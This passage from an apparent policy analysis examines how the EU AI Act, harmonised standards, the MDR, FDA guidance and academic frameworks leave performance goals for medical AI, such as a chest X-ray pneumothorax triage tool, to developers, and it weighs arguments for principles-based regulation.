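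Tamponi and colleagues also looked at the robustness standards that existed or were planned in 2025. Europe had adopted only one international document, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. A second part, on formal mathematical methods, had not become a European standard, and a third, on deliberate attacks and changes in data, was still to come. The researchers concluded that none of this appeared sufficient to meet the Commission's request, which they read as saying that standards should include sectoral detail where relevant. The 2025 version of the request says only that standards "may" include it. JTC 21 could therefore meet the request without writing anything specific to medicine, provided that it offered companies a good enough range of options.

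### Layered standards, and whether a medical one has begun

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards but adding layers beneath them. The top layer would set shared terms, principles and the minimum evidence that every provider must produce. The second would list the disturbances that matter in each domain, their causes and ways to reduce their effects. Below that, the standards bodies would run an online repository of recommended tests, thresholds and benchmarks. Companies could propose new methods and report what had worked, including in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by national authorities.

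For the X-ray software, the top layer might require a test at hospitals that supplied no training data, and a report of the fall in performance and its uncertainty. The medical imaging layer could require the test to include bedside X-rays and patients without a chest drain. The repository could suggest realistic levels of blur, and somebody could update these when hospitals bought new machines. A team would have to invent far less than it does under Article 15.

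The provider would still have to make some of the hardest choices. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on thresholds for each context, but they leave the provider to decide based on the risks it has identified. Advice in the repository would be informative until the standards bodies formally adopted it, so following it would not give a presumption of conformity. Companies would also have an incentive to recommend tests that their own products pass.

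Galisai (2026), at Sapienza University of Rome, proposes a similar structure but is firmer on this point. General standards would define the process and the form of the evidence, while "sectoral profiles" would set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. A profile for chest X-ray triage could then specify a minimum sensitivity. People with clinical knowledge would first have to agree on that minimum, and a committee of AI experts may not include any.

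In recital 21 of the Omnibus, the legislature says that the Commission should ask the standards organisations, "without undue delay", for documents that combine AI Act standards with those under the product laws in Annex I, which include the MDR. The stated aims are legal certainty, lower costs, and less duplication of tests and paperwork. A combined document could achieve all of these by merging two lists of procedures into one, without naming any clinical tests.

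The recital also ties these documents to harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal. For AI, those standards currently cover only quality management, so a combined document for device makers could start by merging EN 18286 with the existing device standard on that subject. A combined document on accuracy would have to wait for an accuracy standard.

No medical project seems to have begun in JTC 21. The Luxembourg data sheet counts 35 standards in development and names 17. The only named standard written for a particular sector is guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure. A medical project could be among the other 18, or could start in one of the committees that already write standards for medical devices. The Commission is due to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers of regulated products can fit the AI Act's duties into their existing risk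 and quality systems.

### Objections to relying on standards bodies

A standard for AI can involve choices that few people would leave to engineers alone, such as the choice between the version of the X-ray software that finds more cases overall and the version that finds equal shares of cases in men and women. Voters cannot remove the members of JTC 21 if they choose badly. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the drafting of these standards is transparent, inclusive and accountable. According to the inquiry document, CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights.

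The Commission can answer that it keeps control, since it writes the request, requires the standards bodies to bring in experts on fundamental rights, and can refuse to cite the result. In a later letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission's detailed reply of February 2026 had clarified several aspects of this role. Another answer is that the risk management draft leaves the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable. But the provider is also a private body, and it profits from a lenient limit. Critics who want JTC 21 to avoid value judgements can't expect it to set the maximum number of missed pneumothoraces. A public authority would have to do that, perhaps through common specifications.

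Industry is also well placed to influence the committees, because a large company can pay an expert to attend meetings for years, while a hospital can rarely spare a radiologist. EU law gives some protection to organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. According to a CEN-CENELEC presentation (2026), these organisations take part in working groups on the same terms as other experts, observe the technical committees, and can comment during both the enquiry and the formal vote. They can also publish an opinion that every voter sees. Patients and doctors have no equivalent body.

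Such participation can have some effect. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning and that the standard strengthens consumer protection. However, the shortcut of October 2025 weakens this reply. If the organisations skip the formal vote, these groups lose one of their two chances to comment, and their remarks in the enquiry can change only the next version. By then, companies may have built their products around the first version.

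Readers usually have to pay for standards, even when EU law gives them legal effect. A draft of the logging standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), costs from 90.50 euros. That is a small expense for a device company, which would need several such documents but would spend far more on its notified body. The price matters more to a patient group or a researcher who wants to check what the company had to do. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because they can't freely read the official one.

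On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission had refused to give them to two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. Because of the ruling, the Commission warns in its request for AI standards that people may be able to obtain the resulting standards through the EU's rules on access to documents. The ruling doesn't oblige anyone to put standards online for free. It also concerned harmonised standards rather than drafts, so it gives little help to a patient group that wants to comment on a draft while the text can still change.

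Standardisation is also slow for a technology that changes every few months. The Commission has blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and the workload has clearly been heavy. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reports that JTC 21 issued a paper giving its experts tips on managing stress. Common specifications would rely on the same small group of experts. Writing the detail into the Act would hardly be quicker, since the legislature took more than three years to pass it and would have to amend it every time a test became outdated.

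## Medical guidance that does name development steps

If the AI Act contains few engineering steps because it covers every sector, texts written only for medicine should contain more. Device regulators and medical researchers have published many such texts, and some are far more specific than the Act, but none of those discussed here sets a minimum accuracy for the X-ray software.

### The MDR's rules on software

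The X-ray company already has to follow the MDR. Annex I, section 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires the company to develop software "in accordance with the state of the art", taking into account the principles of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. The section is most concrete about mobile devices. If radiologists receive alerts on a phone, the company has to consider factors such as the screen's size and contrast ratio. Under section 15, a diagnostic device needs "sufficient accuracy", and the company has to state the limits of that accuracy. This is hardly more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act.

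The same annex does set a numerical threshold for some devices, such as those that enter the body and touch it directly. They may contain more than 0.1% by weight of certain carcinogens and other hazardous substances only if the manufacturer justifies it. A chemist can measure that percentage the same way in a catheter as in an infusion bag, but a sensitivity of 90% could be good for one diagnostic product and dangerous for another. The MDR covers plasters, pacemakers and software, so writing it posed much the same problem within medicine as writing the AI Act did across the whole economy.

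The MDR also requires risk controls to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A notified body could cite standards and guidance as evidence of what that is, so voluntary documents may affect the assessment. According to FME's *MDR Guide for Medical Device Software* (2021), a Dutch industry guide, evidence about the software's life cycle belongs in the technical documentation, so the notified body can ask to see it.

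### IEC 62304 and good machine learning practice

The best-known standard for the life cycle of medical device software is IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It sorts software into three safety classes by the harm a failure could cause, and requires more detailed design records and tests for the higher classes. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, summarise its approach to software changes as controlled modification, impact analysis, verification and validation.

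Suppose a developer at the X-ray company rewrites the code that reads images from one brand of X-ray machine. Under IEC 62304, the company has to work out what else the change could affect, test the software again and keep a record. An auditor can check each step. But software can load every image, calculate a score and log it correctly while still missing half of the small collapsed lungs. IEC 62304 gives the company a process for building the software around the model, but it doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy for the model's predictions.

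The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, addressed machine learning more directly in 2025, when it published ten principles of good practice. They build on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. The principle that developers should keep training and test data independent comes close to an engineering step. An outsider could check whether any patient's images appear in both sets.

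Another principle from the 2021 list, quoted in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is to focus on "the performance of the Human-AI Team" instead of the model alone. For the X-ray company, this would mean testing radiologists while they use the software. The principle does not specify how many radiologists to test or how much they should improve.

### What the FDA recommends testing

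The FDA document that quotes this principle is a draft guidance of more than 50 pages on what companies should submit before selling an AI device. It isn't binding, and the FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. In July 2026, the FDA's website still marked it as a draft, "not for implementation". The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance, which the agency works on as resources permit.

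Even so, the draft covers several points that Article 10 leaves open. Under the draft, test data should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the development data. The FDA suggests that "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate. It also warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices. A European company with images from three German hospitals would therefore have more work before it could sell in the United States.

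The company should also explain how it established the right answer for each image. If it relied on radiologists, it should report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. The FDA recommends that each person label the images without knowing the others' answers. It doesn't specify how many radiologists the company needs, but a company that used only one would find it hard to report disagreement among radiologists.

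The X-ray team should finalize its study plan before testing, including the criteria for success and the reasons for the sample size. It should keep the test data from the model's developers so that they can't adjust the model to fit the data. The FDA generally considers a point estimate unacceptable as the basis for the main analysis. A company could instead compare the lower end of a 95% confidence interval with a performance goal it set beforehand. The company chooses the goal but should justify it clinically, for example with published research.

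One recommendation concerns software that rejects poor-quality images, which may also be the hardest ones to read. The company should recalculate its results as if the software had failed on every rejected image. Suppose the test set contains 400 images with a pneumothorax, and the software rejects 20 of them and flags 353 of the remaining 380. Its sensitivity is 93%, but counting the rejected images as missed lowers this to 88%. An engineer could do this calculation in minutes, and an outsider could repeat it.

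The FDA warns that visualisations used as explanations can "significantly mislead users" and recommends testing them, but it leaves the choice of test to the company. For cybersecurity, however, it names two tests as a minimum: penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, in which they feed it malformed input. These tests suit almost any software, so a general text could have named them too.

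### Planning changes in advance

The FDA finalised its guidance on how companies can update a model after sale in December 2024 and added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), the professional society for regulatory specialists. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

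For instance, the X-ray company might plan to retrain its model every year on new bedside images. It could promise to release the new model only if, on 400 hidden test cases, the model finds at least as many as the old one and raises no more false alarms. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make these updates without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. The guidance sets only a process duty, but the company has to meet the performance requirement it wrote for itself.

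The AI Act also allows planned changes, but Khan and Saeed point out that it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A European company could use the American format, though its notified body might want something else. Experience with the format is still limited. Khan and Saeed cite a study that found few such plans among the machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024. By July 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US regulations, they listed a type of imaging software with "change control plan" in its name.

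### Binding rules for triage software

The most specific binding rule for a product like the X-ray software is 21 CFR 892.2080 (reproduced on FindLaw), a US regulation on software that helps radiologists decide which images to read first. It contains "special controls", conditions that the FDA attaches to a particular type of moderate-risk device.

Its definition of the device settles a design question that Article 13 of the AI Act leaves open. Under that definition, triage software doesn't show the radiologist where on the image to look. It can therefore flag an X-ray for the radiologist, but if it outlines the suspected pneumothorax, it no longer fits this device type.

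The outline could also change the evidence the company needs. Companies mostly test triage software on its own, without radiologists, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. For imaging software that helps with clinical decisions, the FDA usually relies on reader studies, which compare how well doctors do with and without the software. Detection software for chest X-rays has separate FDA guidance, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, which excludes triage products. Heat maps have helped radiologists little in experiments, so a company might reasonably decide that an outline isn't worth a reader study.

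The special controls also require a test set with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts". These cohorts are defined by characteristics that include associated diseases, how the hospital took the image, and confounders (other factors that could distort the result). A chest drain is an obvious confounder for pneumothorax. A company that never separated patients with and without drains would struggle to show that it had complied.

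However, the rule requires only enough cases to characterise the results and confidence intervals for each group. Suppose the test set includes 35 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, and the software finds 32 of them. The sensitivity is 91%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. This would still meet the requirement, because the regulation does not specify how narrow the interval must be. Radiologists will at least see the problem, because the labelling must report the statistical uncertainty and break the results down by relevant confounders. Article 15 of the AI Act does not require developers to report the uncertainty or the breakdown.

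The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. It covers triage of any time-sensitive radiological image, and the FDA (2020) reviewed CuraRad-ICH, a product for brain haemorrhages, under it. Rules for narrower device types don't necessarily set numerical limits either. The special controls for a device that measures iron in the liver, published in the eCFR, require tests of its bias and precision but set no limit for them.

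### Earlier products as an informal benchmark

The 510(k) procedure compares a new device with an earlier one, so the earlier device's results can become an informal benchmark. The results for BriefCase, which flags suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays, could serve as one. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives the results that the FDA evaluated before clearing it. On 619 X-rays, 139 of them with a pneumothorax, BriefCase had a sensitivity of 94.2% (95% interval 89.9% to 97.8%) and a specificity of 90.8% (88.1% to 93.1%). It took 13.1 seconds on average to send a notification.

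A newcomer whose software had a sensitivity of 80% would have to explain the low score. But the comparison is imprecise because the test sets may differ. If the newcomer's test set contains more small collapses, its software could score lower and still be better. The FDA therefore recommends evaluating a device and its comparator on the same patients, but a small company may not have access to a competitor's software.

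The BriefCase figures also need interpreting before a hospital can use them. Pneumothorax appeared in 22% of the test images, and at that rate about three-quarters of the flags are correct. In a hospital where only 2% of X-rays show one, about 17% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The notification time measures how fast the software is, not how much sooner a radiologist reads the image. The special controls list improved time to review as one possible measure of effective triage but don't require it.

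### FUTURE-AI and the design principles of Bakumenko and colleagues

Regulators mostly describe the evidence they want. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, argues that existing frameworks fail to capture best practice for research and development, and that it is unclear which standards, if any, development teams follow. The first claim seems too strong, since several groups have written guidance for this phase. But that guidance is voluntary, so we can't assume that teams use it.

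The broadest example is *FUTURE-AI*, which appeared in the medical journal BMJ in 2025. Over two years, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on six principles and 30 recommendations, from design to monitoring after sale. They saw a need for it partly because the EU expert group's checklist "did not address the unique risks and challenges" of AI in medicine. *FUTURE-AI* advises developers to list what may vary in practice before they test robustness. This gives the X-ray team a development step with medical content, but it doesn't set a minimum score for the test.

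Bakumenko and colleagues, who criticize the general frameworks, offer two principles of their own. Under "Transparent Design", a team prepares explanations of individual predictions, documents the model and its data, and tests whether the explanations are faithful and stable. Under "Operable Design", it checks calibration, measures uncertainty, and tests the model with missing data, on different patient groups, and across hospitals and years.

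They name methods for most of these tasks. For calibration, the options include the expected calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. For uncertainty, they suggest conformal prediction. The software gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one in a chosen share of cases, say 95%, as long as new patients resemble those in the data used to set it up. If the set contains both "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", the software can leave the decision to the radiologist.

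This method could mislead the X-ray team if the 95% guarantee applied to all images together. If only 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, the software could omit the right answer for every patient with one and still include it for 98% of images. The team would need a separate guarantee for images with a pneumothorax. Bakumenko and colleagues don't discuss such a guarantee in their short account of the method.

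They deliberately leave the choice of method to the team because they think a rigid checklist would be either too narrow or too vague to help. This is a fair point about a field that includes both imaging software and sepsis models, but the general frameworks they criticise rest on similar reasoning. Their principles are still more useful to a developer than "be robust", because they name the properties to test and the available measures.

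Bakumenko and colleagues map their principles to a theory of explainability, to interviews with clinicians and to the EU's 2020 White Paper, but not to individual articles of the AI Act. The X-ray company would therefore have to work out which legal duty a calibration plot helps to fulfil. They haven't tested the principles on a real product, and they call for studies that follow development projects over time.

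### Khan and Saeed's eight deliverables

Khan and Saeed do connect their framework to the articles. They call it "compliance by design" and divide a product's life into eight stages, each with a deliverable. The table gives their main legal references but omits most of the standards and guidelines they list. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and EHDS is its 2025 regulation on access to health data.

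| Deliverable | AI Act | Other EU law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended-purpose statement | Article 6, Annex III | MDR Article 2(1) and Rule 11 |
| Map of applicable laws and responsible parties | Articles 6, 16, 25 and 50 | GDPR, EHDS |
| Dataset governance file | Article 10 | GDPR, EHDS |
| Performance and clinical evidence report | Article 15 | MDR Annex XIV |
| Human-oversight protocol | Article 14 | GDPR Article 22 |
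| Assurance file that links the other records | Articles 17, 43, 47 and 48 | Existing MDR documentation |
| Monitoring report | Articles 72 and 73 | MDR Articles 83 to 86 |
| Change-control file | Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | MDR change procedures |

The company can extend or link to records it already keeps under device law, so it doesn't need eight new documents. Links are useful in the dataset file because, if different departments check access, legal basis and representativeness separately, the company might notice a problem only after training the model. For example, it may have lawful access to a set of X-rays and a valid legal basis for using them, yet still breach Article 10 because the images don't represent its patients.

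Khan and Saeed fill in parts of the framework for a hypothetical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. The dataset file has a field for how often the people labelling the data agreed, but sets no minimum. The chatbot's data contain too few consultations with non-native speakers, and the file records this as a known limitation to examine during validation and monitoring. A team could thus complete the file without fixing the gap, and a notified body reading it would have to judge whether the gap was acceptable.

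Their second invented case, a product that flags suspected brain haemorrhages on CT scans, is similar to the X-ray software. The manufacturer calls the product a workflow tool, but Khan and Saeed argue that its classification should reflect how radiologists will foreseeably rely on it, which would put it towards the higher end of the MDR's risk classes. The X-ray company could face the same argument. Khan and Saeed follow the CT case in detail only as far as the data stage, so it doesn't show what a finished performance report would contain.

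Khan and Saeed say that nobody has validated the framework. They propose that a panel of experts apply it to certified products, to see whether the experts reach the same conclusions and how long the work takes. They also want policymakers to commission harmonised standards for Articles 10, 14 and 15, which suggests they don't see their own deliverables as a substitute.

Focusing on one medical specialty doesn't remove the problem. In *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, Ardic and Dinc (2026) propose five tools for heart care, including a protocol for testing software at each hospital and a monitoring plan that links warning signs to actions. They describe these tools as conceptual templates, not validated instruments.

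The next table classifies the main texts by the four kinds of rule.

| Text | Force | Kind of rule | Most specific demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDR, Annex I, section 17 | Binding in the EU | Principles and process duties | Follow the state of the art |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary | Process duties | Analyse the impact of each change |
| Good machine learning practice | Voluntary | Mostly principles | Keep training and test data independent |
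| FDA draft on AI devices | Non-binding | Process duties and a few optional technical specifications | Consider at least three US test sites |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Non-binding | Process duty that leads companies to set their own performance requirements | Plan how to validate each change |
| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Binding in the US | Process duties and a fixed limit on the design | Don't mark a location in the original image |
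| *FUTURE-AI* | Voluntary | Principles and process duties | Test against listed sources of variation |
| Transparent and Operable Design | Research proposal | Process duties with optional methods | Measure calibration |
| Compliance by design | Research proposal | Process duties | Keep a dataset governance file |

### What the X-ray team would still have to decide

A team that had read all of this guidance, rather than only the AI Act, would set aside several hospitals for testing before training the model. It would record which patients had a chest drain and have more than one radiologist label each image independently. It would write down its success criteria, count rejected images as failures in a second analysis, and report a confidence interval for each important group. It would also decide early whether to show an outline, because that could determine which study it needs in the United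 States.

The X-ray team would still have to choose the performance goal, and that choice can decide whether a product passes. BriefCase, with a measured sensitivity of 94.2% and a lower limit of 89.9%, would pass if the lower limit had to exceed 85% and fail if it had to exceed 90%. The team could learn from published research how often radiologists overlook a pneumothorax without software, which would help to justify a goal, but not how many extra false alarms a hospital should accept to find one more case.

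The team would also have to decide how many radiologists should label each image, which patient groups are important enough to analyse separately, and how wide a confidence interval it can accept for the smallest group. A higher standard for any of these would cost money and might delay a product that could already be helping patients.

In the United States, the FDA encourages companies to seek its feedback on their validation plans through a formal programme, so a company may learn that its goal is too low before it runs the study. In Europe, the MDR bars notified bodies from consulting for the companies whose products they assess, so a team may not learn this until the conformity assessment, after it has finished its study.

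## The argument for leaving engineering steps out, premise by premise

Even the US rule for a single type of imaging software leaves the performance goal to the company. This may be deliberate, because there is a serious argument for leaving the steps out. None of the three general texts sets it out in full, but NIST's remarks on risk tolerance, the design of the AI Act and the theory of regulation together supply its parts:

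1. One text has to cover many uses of AI.
2. The right test depends on the use, the data and the model.
3. Methods change faster than law.
4. Developers know their systems better than legislators do.
5. Someone else will supply the missing detail in time.

Therefore, the text should state aims and processes only.

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons not to write steps into a general text, while premises 4 and 5 support the view that leaving them out does no harm. The word "only" requires all five to be strong, because premises that rule out most steps would still allow a few.

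### Many uses and many tests

The economic case for premise 1 comes from Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, who compared two ways of writing law. With a rule, the lawmaker settles the content before anyone acts. With what Kaplow calls a standard, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", the content comes later, from whoever judges the conduct. (The technical standards of CEN and CENELEC would mostly count as rules in this sense.) A rule costs more to write. An open norm costs more to follow, because every company has to work out for itself what the norm requires. In a simplified version of the comparison, the rule is cheaper overall if

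n × (s − r) > C

where n is the number of companies, s is what each spends on interpreting the open norm, r is what each would spend on applying the rule, and C is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose an authority would need €600,000 to develop a good robustness test for pneumothorax software. A company would spend €20,000 on applying that test, or €100,000 on devising its own. The rule then pays for itself from the eighth company onwards. If only three companies made such software, it would waste money.

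The AI Act covers a huge number of uses, many of which have few makers. No legislature has the resources to develop a test for each use, though it could develop tests for the common ones. Kaplow also treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether it gets its content before or after people act. A broad law can include both a simple step that suits every use, such as reporting a confidence interval, and a detailed step for a single use, as the Act does for face recognition. Premise 1 is therefore true, but it explains only why most steps are missing, not why nearly all of them are.

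The most useful theory for premise 2 is in Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which distinguishes three types of regulation that correspond roughly to technical specifications, performance requirements and process duties. Technical specifications suit industries where firms work in similar ways and change slowly. Performance requirements suit industries where the regulator can easily measure results. Process duties make most sense where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

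Makers of medical AI clearly differ. A sepsis model and an X-ray classifier have to withstand different disturbances, so a single specification for both would be useless. Some of their results are harder to measure than others. A regulator can hardly observe how many patients the X-ray software harms, because that also depends on the radiologist and the ward. It can much more easily measure the software's sensitivity on a few hundred X-rays the maker hasn't seen, although the figure means little if those X-rays don't represent the hospital's patients.

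EU law already sets minimum results for some laboratory tests. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1107, which covers the highest-risk tests, a standard HIV screening test must reach a specificity of at least 99.5% in blood donors. HIV tests are used to detect the same infection everywhere, and laboratories agree on how to determine whether someone has it. Detecting a collapsed lung on an X-ray is less clear-cut, but it is still a specific task, much more like detecting HIV than like "AI" in general. Premise 2 therefore rules out a single test for all AI, but not a test for one type of product.

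### Whether methods outrun the law

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority was a leading advocate of regulating by principles, such as a duty to act with integrity. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) explains that supporters hoped this approach would let firms innovate. They also hoped the rules would last in a fast-changing market, because regulators wouldn't have to foresee every development. Detailed rules also invite "creative compliance", in which a firm follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, if the law named the 1,000 X-rays on which every company had to test, a company could tune its software to those images.

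AI offers plenty of evidence for premise 3. If a 2019 law had required a Grad-CAM map with every flag, companies would now have to show radiologists a type of map that has performed poorly in experiments. The requirement would also make little sense for software that answers in sentences.

But a performance requirement doesn't name a method, so a new method doesn't make it obsolete. Sensitivity, confidence intervals and independent test data are much older than the neural networks in today's products. The required number can become outdated, since a minimum sensitivity of 85% might be demanding one year and lax five years later. Even a lax minimum would keep out the worst products, though some companies might treat it as a target and stop improving their products once they reach it.

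Lawmakers can also put detail in parts of the law that are easy to change. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) point to the AI Act's annexes, some of which the Commission can update. One of these is Annex IV, on technical documentation, so the Commission could presumably require test reports to include a confidence interval without new legislation. Premise 3 is therefore a good reason to keep named methods out of the Act's articles, but a weak reason to keep numbers and reporting duties out of its annexes.

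### What developers know, and what they have reason to hide

American meat plants offer a long-running test of premise 4. Since the late 1990s, a system known as HACCP has required each plant to list what could contaminate its products, choose the points in production where it can control each hazard, set its own limit for each point, and record whether it stayed within that limit. Coglianese and Lazer explain that a regulator might prefer this to fixed instructions because even plants that make the same product work differently, and their staff can foresee failures that an inspector would miss. Managers are also more likely to accept rules they wrote themselves. Similarly, the X-ray company's engineers may know that the model struggles with one brand of portable X-ray machine, which no legislator could have guessed.

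But a company may prefer not to record a hazard it knows about. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by recording one that inspectors are unlikely to find and that would be expensive to fix. Process duties can therefore fail where inside knowledge matters most.

Developers may also know less than premise 4 assumes. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, and more than 120 found that even the people responsible for ethics or safety often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, data scientists trusted interpretability charts that they didn't fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Most of the studies weren't about medicine, though, and a device company with radiologists on its staff may do better.

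The results from the meat plants are mixed. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis, which premise 4 entrusts to the firm, was incomplete. The 47 were less than 1% of all plants, so they may not have been typical. Inspectors were present in every plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plan, not whether it was sound. Two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

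Vague criteria make enforcement harder still. If the law requires an "appropriate" procedure, an inspector who rejects one can look arbitrary, and an inspector who is too friendly with the firm can accept almost anything. Notified bodies face the same difficulty when they judge whether data are "sufficiently representative".

Yet Salmonella became roughly 10% to 60% less common in meat, depending on the product, after the plants adopted the system. These before-and-after figures don't account for other causes. The department had also combined the process duty with limits on Salmonella and E. coli, so the improvement could equally be evidence for performance requirements. But in 2001, an appeals court ruled that the Salmonella limit exceeded the department's powers, partly because it counted contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A minimum sensitivity for X-ray software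 could prompt a similar complaint if hospitals supplied poor images.

Premise 4 is about half right. Developers usually know best how their system can fail. But that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how many false alarms a hospital should accept to find one more collapsed lung, because the answer isn't a fact about the system.

### Whether someone else supplies the detail

Theorists who see merit in principles don't expect them to work alone. Black argues that principles need detailed rules beneath them in some areas, and that those rules need principles above them to close loopholes. Even after the Financial Services Authority had cut back its rules, its handbook was still several thousand pages long. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar arrangement in American food regulation, where the binding duty is general and the FDA puts the specifics in non-binding guidance.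 A seafood processor can use other controls if it shows scientifically that they are adequate. The AI Act has much the same structure, with harmonised standards in place of the guidance.

The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5. If nobody supplies the detail, the other four premises show only that it is difficult to write, and nobody has yet supplied most of it. The delayed European standards may still set methods of measurement before August 2028, but nobody is responsible for setting a minimum result for a medical product.

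In the meantime, companies have to guess what a principle requires. After the financial crisis, Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, described the danger that a firm and the final judge interpret a principle differently. A regulator can reduce this danger by issuing guidance or by being lenient with firms that made an honest mistake. If it punishes every minor breach instead, Black expects firms to demand rules until the principles have turned into a detailed rulebook. Uncertainty can also make firms overcautious. One X-ray company might collect far more images than it needs and bring a useful product to hospitals two years late, while a less scrupulous competitor might choose the least demanding reading of "appropriate" and keep to it until someone objects.

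Black also thinks principles work through repeated conversations in which regulators and firms settle what the words mean in particular cases. The FDA's feedback programme lets firms have these conversations before a study begins. Europe's ban on consulting by notified bodies is sensible, but it restricts one of the main ways to clarify the Act's open wording.

On the evidence so far, premise 5 is false for the AI Act. It could still become true for measurement methods, and the postponement to 2028 makes that more likely.

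### What developers do when a text gives no steps

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, more than 100 of which report that guidance on responsible AI is too abstract to apply to real development work. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025 and cover company policies, checklists and software tools as well as laws.

Some developers rewrote checklists to fit their own products and built them into tools they already used. Others worked the NIST framework into their companies' procedures. Since 2023, more teams have had a regular process for testing whether a model treats groups of people fairly. But in one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. People in several other studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, mostly because they had too little time and too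 few staff.

More specific steps would solve only part of this. More than 120 of the studies also found that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work, and a better checklist wouldn't add staff. A binding requirement might, since practitioners often got resources by pointing to existing or expected regulation. Deng and colleagues want regulators to fit requirements to the stages of development, but suspect that making companies justify their trade-offs would work better than rigid templates.

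Their review is good evidence of what practitioners complain about but much weaker evidence of what would help, because interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, although much of what they report is unflattering to large companies.

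McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, studied medical devices in particular. They held four one-hour interviews, two with a software specialist at a regulator and two with the team leader, data scientist and project manager at a device company. The company's team had already brought to market a machine-learning feature that sorts images.

For this team, the company's quality management system filled much of the gap by specifying which risks to record and how to plan and test safeguards. The regulator's specialist recommended a narrow intended purpose, because a company that claimed to monitor "all aspects of diabetes" would need 20 years to gather the evidence. Choosing the error rates was harder, since a novel device has no predecessor to compare it with. The data scientist explained that if a disease progresses slowly and patients return every year,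 missing a case once may do less harm than expected, while false alarms send people to specialists unnecessarily. For a collapsed lung, a missed case would probably do more harm than a false alarm. This difference illustrates premise 2. A quality system can require a team to document its choice of error rates, but the team still has to make that choice itself.

With four participants and one company, the study can't show how common any of this is. The company had also succeeded, so the interviews don't show what happens to teams that misjudge an open requirement and fail.

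Open wording burdens small companies the most. If working out what "appropriate" means costs €100,000, a start-up with annual revenue of €1 million spends 10% of it, while a company with €50 million spends 0.2%. A detailed rule would reduce this cost, but it could also force the start-up to pay for tests its product doesn't need.

Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026), in *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, reviewed 45 articles on health care, finance, energy and defence. They conclude that regulation is fragmented, fits badly with how organisations develop AI, and burdens smaller firms most. They blame "unclear or overly rigid" frameworks for that burden, so their review doesn't show whether lack of clarity or rigidity is worse. The evidence on small firms is also thin. Their table lists six different works on the subject, none under health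 care.

None of this research compares similar teams with and without detailed rules, so it can't show that engineering steps would have made any product safer. A researcher could get better evidence by counting how many errors from one type of medical software reached patients before and after a regulator introduced a minimum result.

### Results from other fields

Finance is a poor guide, although people often cite it. After the crisis, critics blamed principles for letting banks do as they pleased, and the Financial Services Authority began to call its approach "outcome based" instead. But Black notes that detailed rules didn't do particularly well either. Black also reports a more useful idea from the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, that principles suit firms that know what to do and want to do it, while clear-cut rules work better on firms that neither know nor care. Medical AI presumably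 has both kinds of firm, and whoever writes a general text can't tell in advance which kind will read it.

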